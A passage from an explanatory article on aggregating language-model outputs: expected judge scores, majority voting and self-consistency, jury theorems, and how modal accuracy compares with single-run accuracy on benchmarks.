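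Most of the gain in this test came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs. The mean was right for 72% of those pairs, while a tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. By the same calculation, it accounts for about 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. Rounding the mean to a whole score brought many ties back, and GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 85.2%. With the median, it was 84.6%.

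If the judge writes an explanation first, the scores become less spread out, and the mean moves closer to the mode. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. When the researchers took the mean of the judges' scores, accuracy was higher without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. However, small judges often needed the explanation when they had to name the better response directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on another dataset, MT-Bench, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

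*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that expected scores agreed better with human ratings than the most probable scores did in most of 30 combinations of model and dataset. It tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best in at least one combination. A yes-or-no verdict can also be turned into an expected score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that mean "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". The result can be used to rank many answers, whereas a sampled verdict only sorts them into two groups.

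Averaging over a judge's possible scores can also compensate for its other faults. In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), Zawistowski had models rate 1,600 news summaries by choosing from options labeled A to E. At temperatures up to 1, the expected score was almost the same as the greedy one, because the models put nearly all the probability on one option. At a temperature of 10, the correlation between Mistral 7B's relevance scores and human ratings rose from 0.06 with the greedy score to 0.28 with the expected one. But when Zawistowski averaged the ratings from two prompts that listed the options in opposite orders, the greedy score reached 0.25 and the expected score 0.30. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from reducing the effect of option order.

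### Predicting numbers

Averaging helps less when a model predicts a number directly. Lukasik and colleagues had PaLM 2 models of three sizes rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They drew 16 samples per question and used the mean for similarity, scored by squared error, and the median for stars, scored by absolute error.

| Task and measure of error | Model size | Greedy decoding | Mean or median of 16 samples |
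|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, root mean squared error | Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 |
| | Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 |
| Stars, mean absolute error | Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| | Largest | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The mean and median gave lower errors at every size, but the advantage shrank for larger models. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models' predictions were sometimes less spread out. When nearly all the probability is on one number, the mode, median and mean are almost the same. Lukasik and colleagues also gave more weight to the more probable samples, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.25. The averages in the table therefore come from a sharper distribution than the model's own.

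When there are few possible values, one can compute the model's probability for each instead of sampling. *RELISH* (2026), a study of methods for numerical prediction, does this for one of the methods it compares, using the eleven multiples of ten from 0 to 100 for translation quality. Using a fixed list of values can give a larger error than sampling. On the similarity task, Lukasik and colleagues found that the largest FLAN-T5 model they tested had an error of 0.676 with sampling, 0.713 with greedy decoding and 0.741 with a list of 11 equally spaced values.

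Averaging can't correct a badly wrong distribution. According to *TRACT* (2025), the error can remain high if the model was trained with the ordinary next-token loss, which penalizes every wrong number equally, no matter how far it is from the right one. To address this, *TRACT* builds on regression-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to reduce the squared error of its expected value.

### When a random draw is wanted

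Suppose 60% of a population prefers tea and 40% prefers coffee, and a model imitating a member of that population answers "tea" with probability 60% and "coffee" with probability 40%. A researcher who simulates 1,000 people by taking the mode each time gets 1,000 tea drinkers. Random draws give about 600 tea drinkers and 400 coffee drinkers. The mode is the best guess about any one person, but the researcher needs the mixture of preferences in the population. Random draws also suit a request for 20 story ideas, because taking the mode each time would give the same idea 20 times.

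Huang and Yuan give a more general reason to sample. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a random output has the same distribution as the outputs of the people the model imitates, so it is as good as theirs on average. Eikema and Aziz tested how well random outputs match human ones by comparing the words, word pairs and word order of translations with those of the training data. Random translations were usually closer to the training data than beam search translations, and often about as close as human translations.

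Random draws can't add variety that the distribution lacks. Zawistowski asked the model Mixtral for a creative paraphrase of "My name is John Kennedy" and searched for all the likely outputs. Even at a temperature of 2, "I go by the name of Kennedy John" had a probability of 73%. The other outputs with a probability above 0.1% all used "JFK", sometimes with added comments.

Training on human preferences can make this worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier findings that such training can "collapse" a model's output distribution. In its own comparison, the wording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of the base version. Rephrasing the question in a simulated survey could therefore change the shares of tea and coffee drinkers, however many draws the researcher takes.

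### Which answers count as the same

The mode depends on which outputs one treats as the same answer. Suppose a model writes "1/2" with probability 0.22, "0.5" with 0.18 and "1/3" with 0.25, and the rest is spread across other answers. The mode is "1/3" if one compares the outputs as text, but one half, with probability 0.40, if one compares them as numbers. This choice doesn't affect the mean or the median, because "1/2" and "0.5" have the same value.

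*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the problem for multiple-choice questions. If the correct option is "computer", the model may give part of its probability to "PC", which is equally correct but not on the list, and a wrong option may then get more probability than "computer". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for when this can't happen. If the text outside the list has less total probability than the gap between the top two options, no redistribution of it can change which option is most probable.

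Coarser groups can also change which answer is most probable. In the keyboard example, the most probable rating is 5 stars, but if the user only wants to know whether the rating is above 3 stars, the most probable answer is no, with a probability of 0.6. Both groupings are valid. Under 0–1 loss, two outputs belong in the same group if the user would treat them as the same answer.

For a continuous quantity, such as a length, any exact value has probability zero, so right-or-wrong scoring treats all reports as equally bad. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that no other loss function makes the mode the best report in general. In practice, one has to round the answers or sort them into bins, and the most probable bin can depend on the bins' width and position.

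Normalization means converting equivalent answers to one standard form before counting them. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats multiple-choice responses as equivalent if they pick the same option, and mathematical responses as equivalent if their final answers are mathematically equal. For programs, one can run all the candidates on the same inputs and group them by their outputs. The exact rule sometimes makes little difference. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov et al., 2023), voting on the results of Python programs solved 29.8% of problems when the results had to match exactly and 30.3% with looser rules, compared with 26.0% for greedy decoding.

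If no fixed rule covers all the equivalent forms, a language model can cluster the answers by meaning instead. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, prompts a model to compare three answers and treat "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as a match. If at least two answers match, the model returns one of them word for word. Nakkiran and colleagues use a language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both count for Paris.

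### Letting the model find the consensus

Universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced, leaves both the grouping and the counting to the model. The method samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt, and asks the model to select the most consistent one. It needs no extraction rule, so it also works for summaries and other long texts. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, it was almost as accurate as a majority vote on two sets of mathematics problems:

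| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.7% | 30.8% |
| One random sample | 82.9% | 28.0% |
| Majority vote | 90.4% | 37.9% |
| Universal self-consistency | 90.2% | 37.4% |

The method also helped on open-ended questions, for which an ordinary vote isn't possible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. For summaries of government reports, the score for word overlap with a human summary rose from 38.8 to 40.2. It reached 42.4 when the prompt asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, so consensus was not the best criterion for that task.

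The main weakness is that language models don't count reliably. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of samples from eight to 16 on GSM8K, accuracy fell and the selected response matched the majority vote less often. They suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and with counting.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, found a larger loss with Llama 3.1 8B and ten samples. Average accuracy across six short-answer benchmarks was 64.3% for a single answer, 72.2% for a majority vote and 67.7% for universal self-consistency. On MATH, the response the model selected belonged to the largest group of matching answers for only 72% of questions, compared with 64% for a random choice. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 91% and 84%.

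Their own method adds six trained tokens to the end of each response and uses the model's internal representation of these tokens to summarize the response's meaning. It then selects the response most similar to the others, much like minimum Bayes risk decoding with similarity of meaning as the utility. With Llama 3.1 8B, the selected response was in the largest group for 94% of the MATH questions, and average accuracy on the short-answer benchmarks was 72.3%, about the same as for a majority vote. On tasks with long answers, the method's average score was 65.2, only slightly higher than the 64.8 for universal self-consistency.

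Long answers often contain many separate facts, and every sample may miss some of the right ones. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) therefore merges samples instead of choosing one. It draws 50 responses, splits them into sentences, clusters the sentences by meaning and discards the small clusters. The model then writes a new answer from one sentence per remaining cluster. On ambiguous questions that need several facts, ChatGPT's merged answers contained 44.1% of the expected short answers, compared with 37.1% for a single response and 37.9% for universal self-consistency, which usually picked the first response in the list. The merged answers were nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the gain.

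## When the most probable answer is the correct one

Reporting the mode removes the randomness of a single run, but the mode is still wrong if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the correct one. The theorems about when voting finds the truth are much older than language models. They come from the study of juries and elections, in which many people vote on a question that has a correct answer.

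### Two possible answers

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first such theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern terms. Suppose there are two options, each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is more than 1/2, the probability that the majority is right rises with every two voters added to an odd-sized group, and tends to 1 as the group grows.

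The same calculation applies to a model that answers one yes-or-no question several times. If each run is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three runs is right when at least two of them are, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives figures for larger groups: 0.753 for 11 votes, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct ones settles near 0.6, so it becomes less likely to fall below one half.

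The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If each run gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and the wrong answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote of 11 runs is right with probability 0.247, and a vote of 101 runs with probability 0.021. If both answers have probability 0.5, voting makes no difference.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a case in which voting over repeated runs helped on some questions and hurt on others. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged whether the work of coding agents met a list of criteria. For 80.2% of the criteria, more than half of nine runs gave the correct verdict, and a vote of seven runs was right 99.6% of the time. For the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with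 nine. The 0% was guaranteed, because the same nine runs were used to sort the criteria into the two groups. The 10.5% is more informative, because it shows that the model gave the wrong verdict on these criteria in about nine runs out of ten.

### More than two possible answers

List and Goodin proved that, with more than two options, the correct answer is more likely than any other to receive the most votes as long as it is more probable than each wrong option. Its probability of winning then tends to 1 as the number of votes grows. With *k* options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, any probability above 1/*k* is enough.

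In one of their examples, each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.3 and the four wrong ones with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that the correct option wins outright is 0.360 with 11 votes, 0.653 with 51, 0.812 with 101 and 0.980 with 301. But if one wrong option had probability 0.5 and another 0.2, the correct option would almost never win a large vote, even though its own probability would still be 0.3.

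Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows how much a vote's accuracy depends on the way errors are distributed. If there are three options and the correct one has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, the accuracy tends to 0 as the number of samples grows if all the errors fall on one rival, and to 1 if they are split evenly between two. The difference is small when there are few samples. By Liu's formulas, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.48 and ties are broken at random, a vote of three is right 47.0% of the time in the first case and 53.5% in the second.

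Voting appears to be less dependable on multiple-choice questions. In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) call a model "aligned" to a question if its modal answer is correct and "misaligned" if it is not. On GSM8K, where the model can answer with any number, the vote's error rate fell steadily as they drew more samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the error rate often rose over some ranges of sample size and fell over others. Feng and colleagues suggest that wrong answers scatter when the model can write anything, whereas a short list of options forces them together. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and the researchers used a different model for each.

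### From one question to a benchmark

Single-sample accuracy on a benchmark is the average probability of the correct answer across the questions. Modal accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most probable one. If the correct answer to a question has a probability of 0.45, the question counts as 0.45 toward single-sample accuracy. It counts as 1 toward modal accuracy if the most probable wrong answer has a probability of 0.30, and as 0 if that answer has a probability of 0.55.

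Single-sample accuracy therefore says little about modal accuracy. In all three of these made-up benchmarks, a single run is right 48% of the time:

| Benchmark | Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Modal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors gather on one rival | 0.48 on every question | 0.52 | 0% |
| Errors scatter | 0.48 on every question | 0.26 and 0.26 | 100% |
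| Mixed | 0.60 on six questions in ten | 0.40 | 60% |
| | 0.30 on the other four | 0.50 and 0.20 | |

In the mixed benchmark, single-sample accuracy is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48. As the number of samples grows, the gain from voting approaches 12 percentage points, because accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on six of the questions and falls from 30% to 0% on the other four.

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved that the accuracy of a majority vote converges to modal accuracy as the number of samples grows. They concluded that no number of samples from a fixed model can bring voting to perfect accuracy unless something outside the vote can check the answers. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study the same limit, which they also call best-of-∞.

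Komiyama and colleagues also show that picking a model at random for each run can raise modal accuracy above that of the best single model. It can't do this for single-sample accuracy, which is then a weighted average of the models' accuracies. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.45 and a wrong answer with probability 0.55, but the wrong answer is X for one model and Y for the other. Each model's mode is wrong. In an equal mixture, the correct answer still has probability 0.45, while X and Y have 0.275 each, so the mode is correct. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, they found a modal accuracy of 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 93.3% for a mixture of the two.

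### Accuracy that rises and then falls

As the number of runs grows, a vote becomes more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, so its overall accuracy can change direction. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on 500 fact-checking questions with four options. The vote's accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of runs from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, the model chose the correct verdict, "refuse", in 34% of runs and "not enough evidence" in 56%, so a vote over many runs was always wrong.

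Chen, Davis and colleagues call a question "easy" if the vote across a model's runs settles on the right answer as the number of runs grows, and "difficult" if it settles on a wrong one. They found that 53% of the high-school physics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, were easy for GPT-3.5 and 47% were difficult. With more runs, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the difficult ones.

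The two groups can change at different speeds. Suppose a question has two options and a run is right with probability *q*. Adding two runs to a vote of 2*n* + 1 can change the result only if a single vote decided it and both new runs go against the winner. Liu gives the resulting change in accuracy as

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose *n* + 1 runs out of 2*n* + 1. The last factor is positive when *q* is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so each question moves in only one direction. The middle factor shrinks quickly when *q* is close to 0 or 1 and slowly when *q* is close to 1/2. Questions near 1/2 therefore go on changing after the others have settled.

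In one of Liu's examples, a run is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Runs per question | Questions at 0.9 | Questions at 0.4 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 24.7% | 77.4% |
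| 101 | 100% | 2.1% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Five runs are best here. With more runs, accuracy on the questions at 0.9 can barely rise, while accuracy on those at 0.4 can still fall a long way. Chen, Davis and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of runs in benchmarks with two such groups, and it gives 4.6 for this one. However, their theorem about which benchmarks show accuracy rising and then falling has an inequality reversed, so as written it implies that accuracy in this example never stops rising.

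Liu constructed four other benchmarks in which a single run is also right 75% of the time:

| Questions | Effect of more runs | Modal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 always right, 1/4 always wrong | None | 75% |
| 2/3 always right, 1/3 at 0.25 | Falls quickly | 66.7% |
| 7/12 always right, 5/24 at 0.6, 5/24 at 0.2 | Falls up to five runs, then rises | 79.2% |
| 24/49 always right, 25/49 at 0.51 | Rises slowly | 100% |

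In the last benchmark, even 1,001 runs per question bring accuracy only to about 87%. Liu also proves that results for a few numbers of runs can't, in general, determine the limit. For example, if a single run had a 0.51 chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over 11 runs would be right 52.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% if the chance were 0.49. With more runs, the first accuracy would approach 100% and the second 0%.

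Falling accuracy seems to be the exception in practice. Komiyama and colleagues found that the accuracy of voting with GPT-OSS-20B kept rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four of their benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on more than half of 198 hard science problems, even though it slightly raised their average accuracy.

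### Independent runs and shared errors

Whether runs of the same model satisfy Condorcet's assumption of independence depends on what one holds fixed. They may seem to violate it because they share the same training, weights and prompt.

For a given question, the runs are independent if the program makes fresh random draws each time. Someone who knew the answer distribution would then learn nothing about the second answer from the first. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, notes that independence can fail if the server reuses hidden state between calls, one call's output influences another, or the random draws are correlated.

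For a question picked at random from a benchmark, the runs are usually not independent. If the first run is right, the question is more likely to be easy for the model, so the second run is more likely to be right too. In the mixed benchmark above, the second run is right with probability 0.525 if the first was right and 0.438 if it was wrong, compared with 0.48 overall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two main assumptions. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters, such as a misleading witness. But the more we hold fixed, the less plausible it is that voters are right more than half the time in every case. A language model's runs are independent when the question is fixed, but on some questions the model is usually wrong. Across the whole benchmark, the model may be right more often than not, but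 its runs are no longer independent.

A later jury theorem drops the requirement that voters be right more than half of the time in every case. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which voters are right more than half of the time, plus half the share in which they are right exactly half of the time. For yes-or-no questions, this is modal accuracy with ties counted as half. *Odds Law* (2026) states the same result as a minimum error rate that remains however many voters are added.

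This theorem also gives a condition under which accuracy never falls as the group grows. For any distance from 1/2, cases in which the probability of being right is that far above 1/2 must be at least as common as cases in which it is that far below. Liu's rising and falling benchmark doesn't meet the condition, because the probability is 0.4 for 30% of its questions and 0.6 for none of them.

When the correct answers are known, two runs per question are enough to detect shared errors. Suppose a single run is right 70% of the time on each of two yes-or-no benchmarks. On the first, the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so two runs are both right 49% of the time, and a vote of three raises accuracy to 78.4%. On the second, the model is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so two runs are both right 70% of the time, and voting doesn't change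 accuracy, however many votes are used. Liu proves that a vote of three changes accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree.

A model that is less accurate on single answers can therefore be more accurate after a vote. Liu tested small models on whether a sentence answers a given question. With a single run, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 percentage points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2, but with a vote over five runs it was 1.04 points more accurate. Voting could remove more of Phi's errors because more of them varied from run to run.

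Agreement between runs is not evidence that they are right. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to emulate individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the worst-represented group of voters, the errors with five runs were statistically indistinguishable from those with one. The paper attributes this to errors that are "systematic rather than independent". In the terms used above, the runs could still be independent for each voter, like tosses of a coin that nearly always lands heads. Voting across runs fails because, for some voters, the model gives the wrong answer in most runs.

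Different models can also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of the loss may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But these models also tended to make the same errors, whereas the two models in the X and Y example make different errors, which a mixture can correct.

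Difficult questions alone can produce some of this agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) therefore compared the accuracy of a real panel of nine judge models with that of a simulated panel, whose judges had the same individual error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The gap in accuracy measures the effect of shared errors that difficulty doesn't explain. The nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

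### Why good averages don't guarantee a correct mode

A model that is right in 90% of single runs can have a wrong mode on almost a fifth of the questions. When the mode is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of less than 1/2. So if *s* is single-sample accuracy and *m* is modal accuracy, *s* is at most *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, which means *m* is at least 2*s* − 1. For *s* = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8. The worst case is a model that is always right on about 80% of the questions and, on the rest, splits its probability almost evenly between the correct answer and one slightly more probable wrong answer. When *s* is 0.5 or less, the bound allows a modal accuracy of zero.

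If a model gives the correct answer to a single question a probability above 1/2, that answer must be the mode. But one can't check this condition without knowing which answer is correct. One can estimate the modal answer's probability from samples, but calibration links that probability to accuracy only on average across questions.

Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 on each of 100 questions. The more probable answer, the mode, is correct on 70 questions, and the other is correct on 30. A randomly sampled answer is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the mode. Drawing more samples would only make the mode's 30 errors more consistent, and the probabilities don't identify those errors because they are the same on every question.

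An average can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose that, of the questions on which a model's mode has a probability of 0.7, half are about history and half are about chemistry. If the mode is correct on 95% of the history questions and 45% of the chemistry questions, it is correct on 70% overall. The model is then perfectly calibrated at that level, even though its mode is wrong on most of the chemistry questions.

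Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a model will be calibrated when it can easily estimate, before it starts writing, how probable each of its possible answers is. Reasoning before answering makes this harder because the answer depends on work the model has not yet done, and they found that it breaks calibration even on average. The answer distribution can still indicate how hard a problem is. On MATH-500, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the mode's lead over the runner-up, measured relative to sampling noise, tended to be smaller and more variable on harder problems. But a clear lead shows only that the model strongly favors an answer, which may still be wrong.

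## How much accuracy the most probable answer adds over a single answer

Researchers measure how much the most probable answer helps by running a model many times on each question of a benchmark and comparing the accuracy of a majority vote with that of a single answer. The gain depends on the number of votes and on whether the single answer comes from greedy decoding or from a random run. Since 2022, published gains have ranged from slightly below zero to more than 20 percentage points.

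### The scores that benchmarks report

Five scores are in common use. The last column gives the expected value of each when the model answers the earlier word problem five times. The model gives the correct answer, 12, with a probability of 0.40.

| Score | What it measures | Word problem, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | Whether the greedy run is right | 0% or 100% |
| Average over k runs, or pass@1 | Single-sample accuracy | 40% |
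| Majority at k, or maj@k | Whether the most frequent of k answers is right | 56% |
| pass@k | Whether at least one of k answers is right | 92% |
| pass^k | Whether all k answers are right | 1% |

As the number of runs grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches modal accuracy, which is 100% here. Across a benchmark, pass@k rises towards the share of questions the model ever answers correctly, and pass^k falls towards the share it always answers correctly.

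Averaging a model's score over more runs makes the score less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions. When Mehta scored the models on one randomly chosen run per question, their ranking differed from the ranking by averages over all ten runs 29.3% of the time.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k and pass^k from a somewhat larger number of stored runs. If *c* of *n* runs are right and one picks *k* of them at random, then

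pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If five of six runs are right, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is only 33%.

### The gap between pass@k and the majority vote

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the difference between pass@k and maj@k as the headroom that voting leaves on questions where a correct answer was among the runs but did not win the vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this difference the "identifiability gap", the share of questions that a model can solve but whose correct answer it can't pick out.

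The gap tends to persist because pass@k counts rare successes. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, at least one of 100 runs is right 87% of the time. A vote over those runs will almost never return the correct answer if some wrong answer is much more common. To benefit from the rare success, a user needs a way to recognize it, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker. Bay and Yearick argue that most applications have no reliable check, so the vote is a better guide to the accuracy users would get.

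However, a large gap doesn't always mean that the model can solve the missing questions. Part of the gap may close with more votes. In the word problem, pass@5 exceeds maj@5 by 36 points, but the gap shrinks toward zero as votes are added, because the correct answer is the mode. Another part may be luck, since someone who guesses blindly among four options gets at least one of five guesses right 76% of the time, while a vote over those guesses is right only 25% of the time.

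Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, measured all three scores for six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 32 runs per question:

| Benchmarks | Single run | Majority of 32 | At least one of 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| AMC 2023 and MATH500 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

Voting closed about two thirds of the gap between single-run accuracy and pass@32 on the harder competition problems, and about half on the easier ones. Most of these problems require a number or an expression rather than a choice among a few options, so blind guessing probably explains little of the remaining gap.

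### Early results with greedy decoding as the baseline

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on arithmetic, commonsense questions and simple symbol puzzles. They used four families of models, and the largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. They ran each 40-sample vote ten times and compared the average accuracy with that of greedy decoding.

Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was 12.5 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA. Weaker models did not always gain more. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and its accuracy at predicting coin flips stayed at about 50%.

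Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its complete text. With this weighting, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, only 3.4 points above greedy decoding. Most of the gain from voting therefore depended on counting many different texts equally towards the same answer.

A comparison with greedy decoding can understate the gain over an ordinary run, because a greedy run is often better than a random one. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the two for seven models. They sampled at a temperature of 1, with 128 runs for GSM8K and for the programming problems of HumanEval, and 32 for MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each cell gives greedy accuracy first and the average over random runs second:

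| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5%, 83.8% | 89.6%, 84.1% | 82.6%, 82.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.6%, 64.4% | 58.5%, 31.8% | 47.8%, 50.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 83.5%, 72.0% | 67.7%, 48.2% | 64.4%, 61.7% |

Greedy decoding scored higher than random runs for all seven models on GSM8K and HumanEval, and for all except Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Redux. On the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval, random runs did slightly better for six of the seven. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because its requests are easier and less often about programming. The random runs used a temperature of 1, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with runs at the lower temperatures that many developers use.

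In one example, Qwen2 7B answered a question about missed karate classes correctly with greedy decoding but wrongly in 89% of 128 random runs. But the greedy reasoning was faulty. The model subtracted a price of 6 dollars from 10 and took the result, 4, as the number of classes, which happened to be correct.

The baseline can change the measured gain considerably. In the earlier GSM8K results of Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, voting scored 4.7 points higher than greedy decoding and 7.5 points higher than a random run.

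### Eleven reasoning models with at least 80 answers per question

Komiyama and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between single-sample accuracy and modal accuracy. They collected at least 80 answers per question from each of 11 open models, all with at most 32 billion parameters and most of them released in 2025. They treated the most frequent of these answers as the mode. Each cell gives single-sample accuracy first and modal accuracy second, and a dash marks a combination without results:

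| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 78.9%, 90.0% | 76.2%, 86.7% | – | – |
| Datarus-R1-14B | 51.6%, 73.3% | 37.0%, 60.0% | – | – |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5%, 86.7% | 62.7%, 76.7% | 66.1%, 69.2% | 94.5%, 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0%, 90.0% | 74.4%, 90.0% | 64.2%, 72.2% | 92.8%, 96.0% |
| LIMO-v2 | 62.0%, 80.0% | 52.7%, 70.0% | – | – |
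| MetaStone-S1-32B | 82.0%, 86.7% | 74.7%, 80.0% | 67.0%, 70.7% | 94.7%, 95.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 71.6%, 86.7% | 60.0%, 73.3% | 58.4%, 62.6% | 93.8%, 95.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.9%, 86.7% | 64.3%, 83.3% | 65.8%, 72.7% | 87.8%, 94.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 73.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0%, 86.7% | 74.4%, 80.0% | – | 94.6%, 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.5%, 93.3% | 85.8%, 90.0% | 72.0%, 73.2% | 95.4%, 96.0% |

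Modal accuracy was higher than single-run accuracy in all 35 combinations. The average gain was 11.3 points on AIME 2024, 12.3 on AIME 2025, 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and 2.2 on MATH500. The gain on MATH500 could not be large because single runs were already right about 94% of the time.

The six models gained an average of 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 10.6 on AIME 2024, even though all six were less accurate in single runs on GPQA and so had more room to improve. Their errors on GPQA must have been more consistent. This agrees with the suggestion by Feng and colleagues that a short list of options makes wrong answers coincide more often, although the two benchmarks also differ in subject.

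Models with the same single-sample accuracy can gain different amounts from using their most common answer. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B were both right in 74.4% of runs, but the most common answer was right on 90.0% of problems for GPT-OSS-20B and 80.0% for Qwen3-14B.

GPT-OSS-20B's gain came from the 27 of 30 problems on which the correct answer was the most common one. Single runs were right 82% of the time on these problems, and always reporting the most common answer raises that to 100%. On the other three problems, doing so lowers accuracy from 7% to zero. For one of the 27 problems, the correct answer appeared in only 17 of 85 runs but was still the most common.

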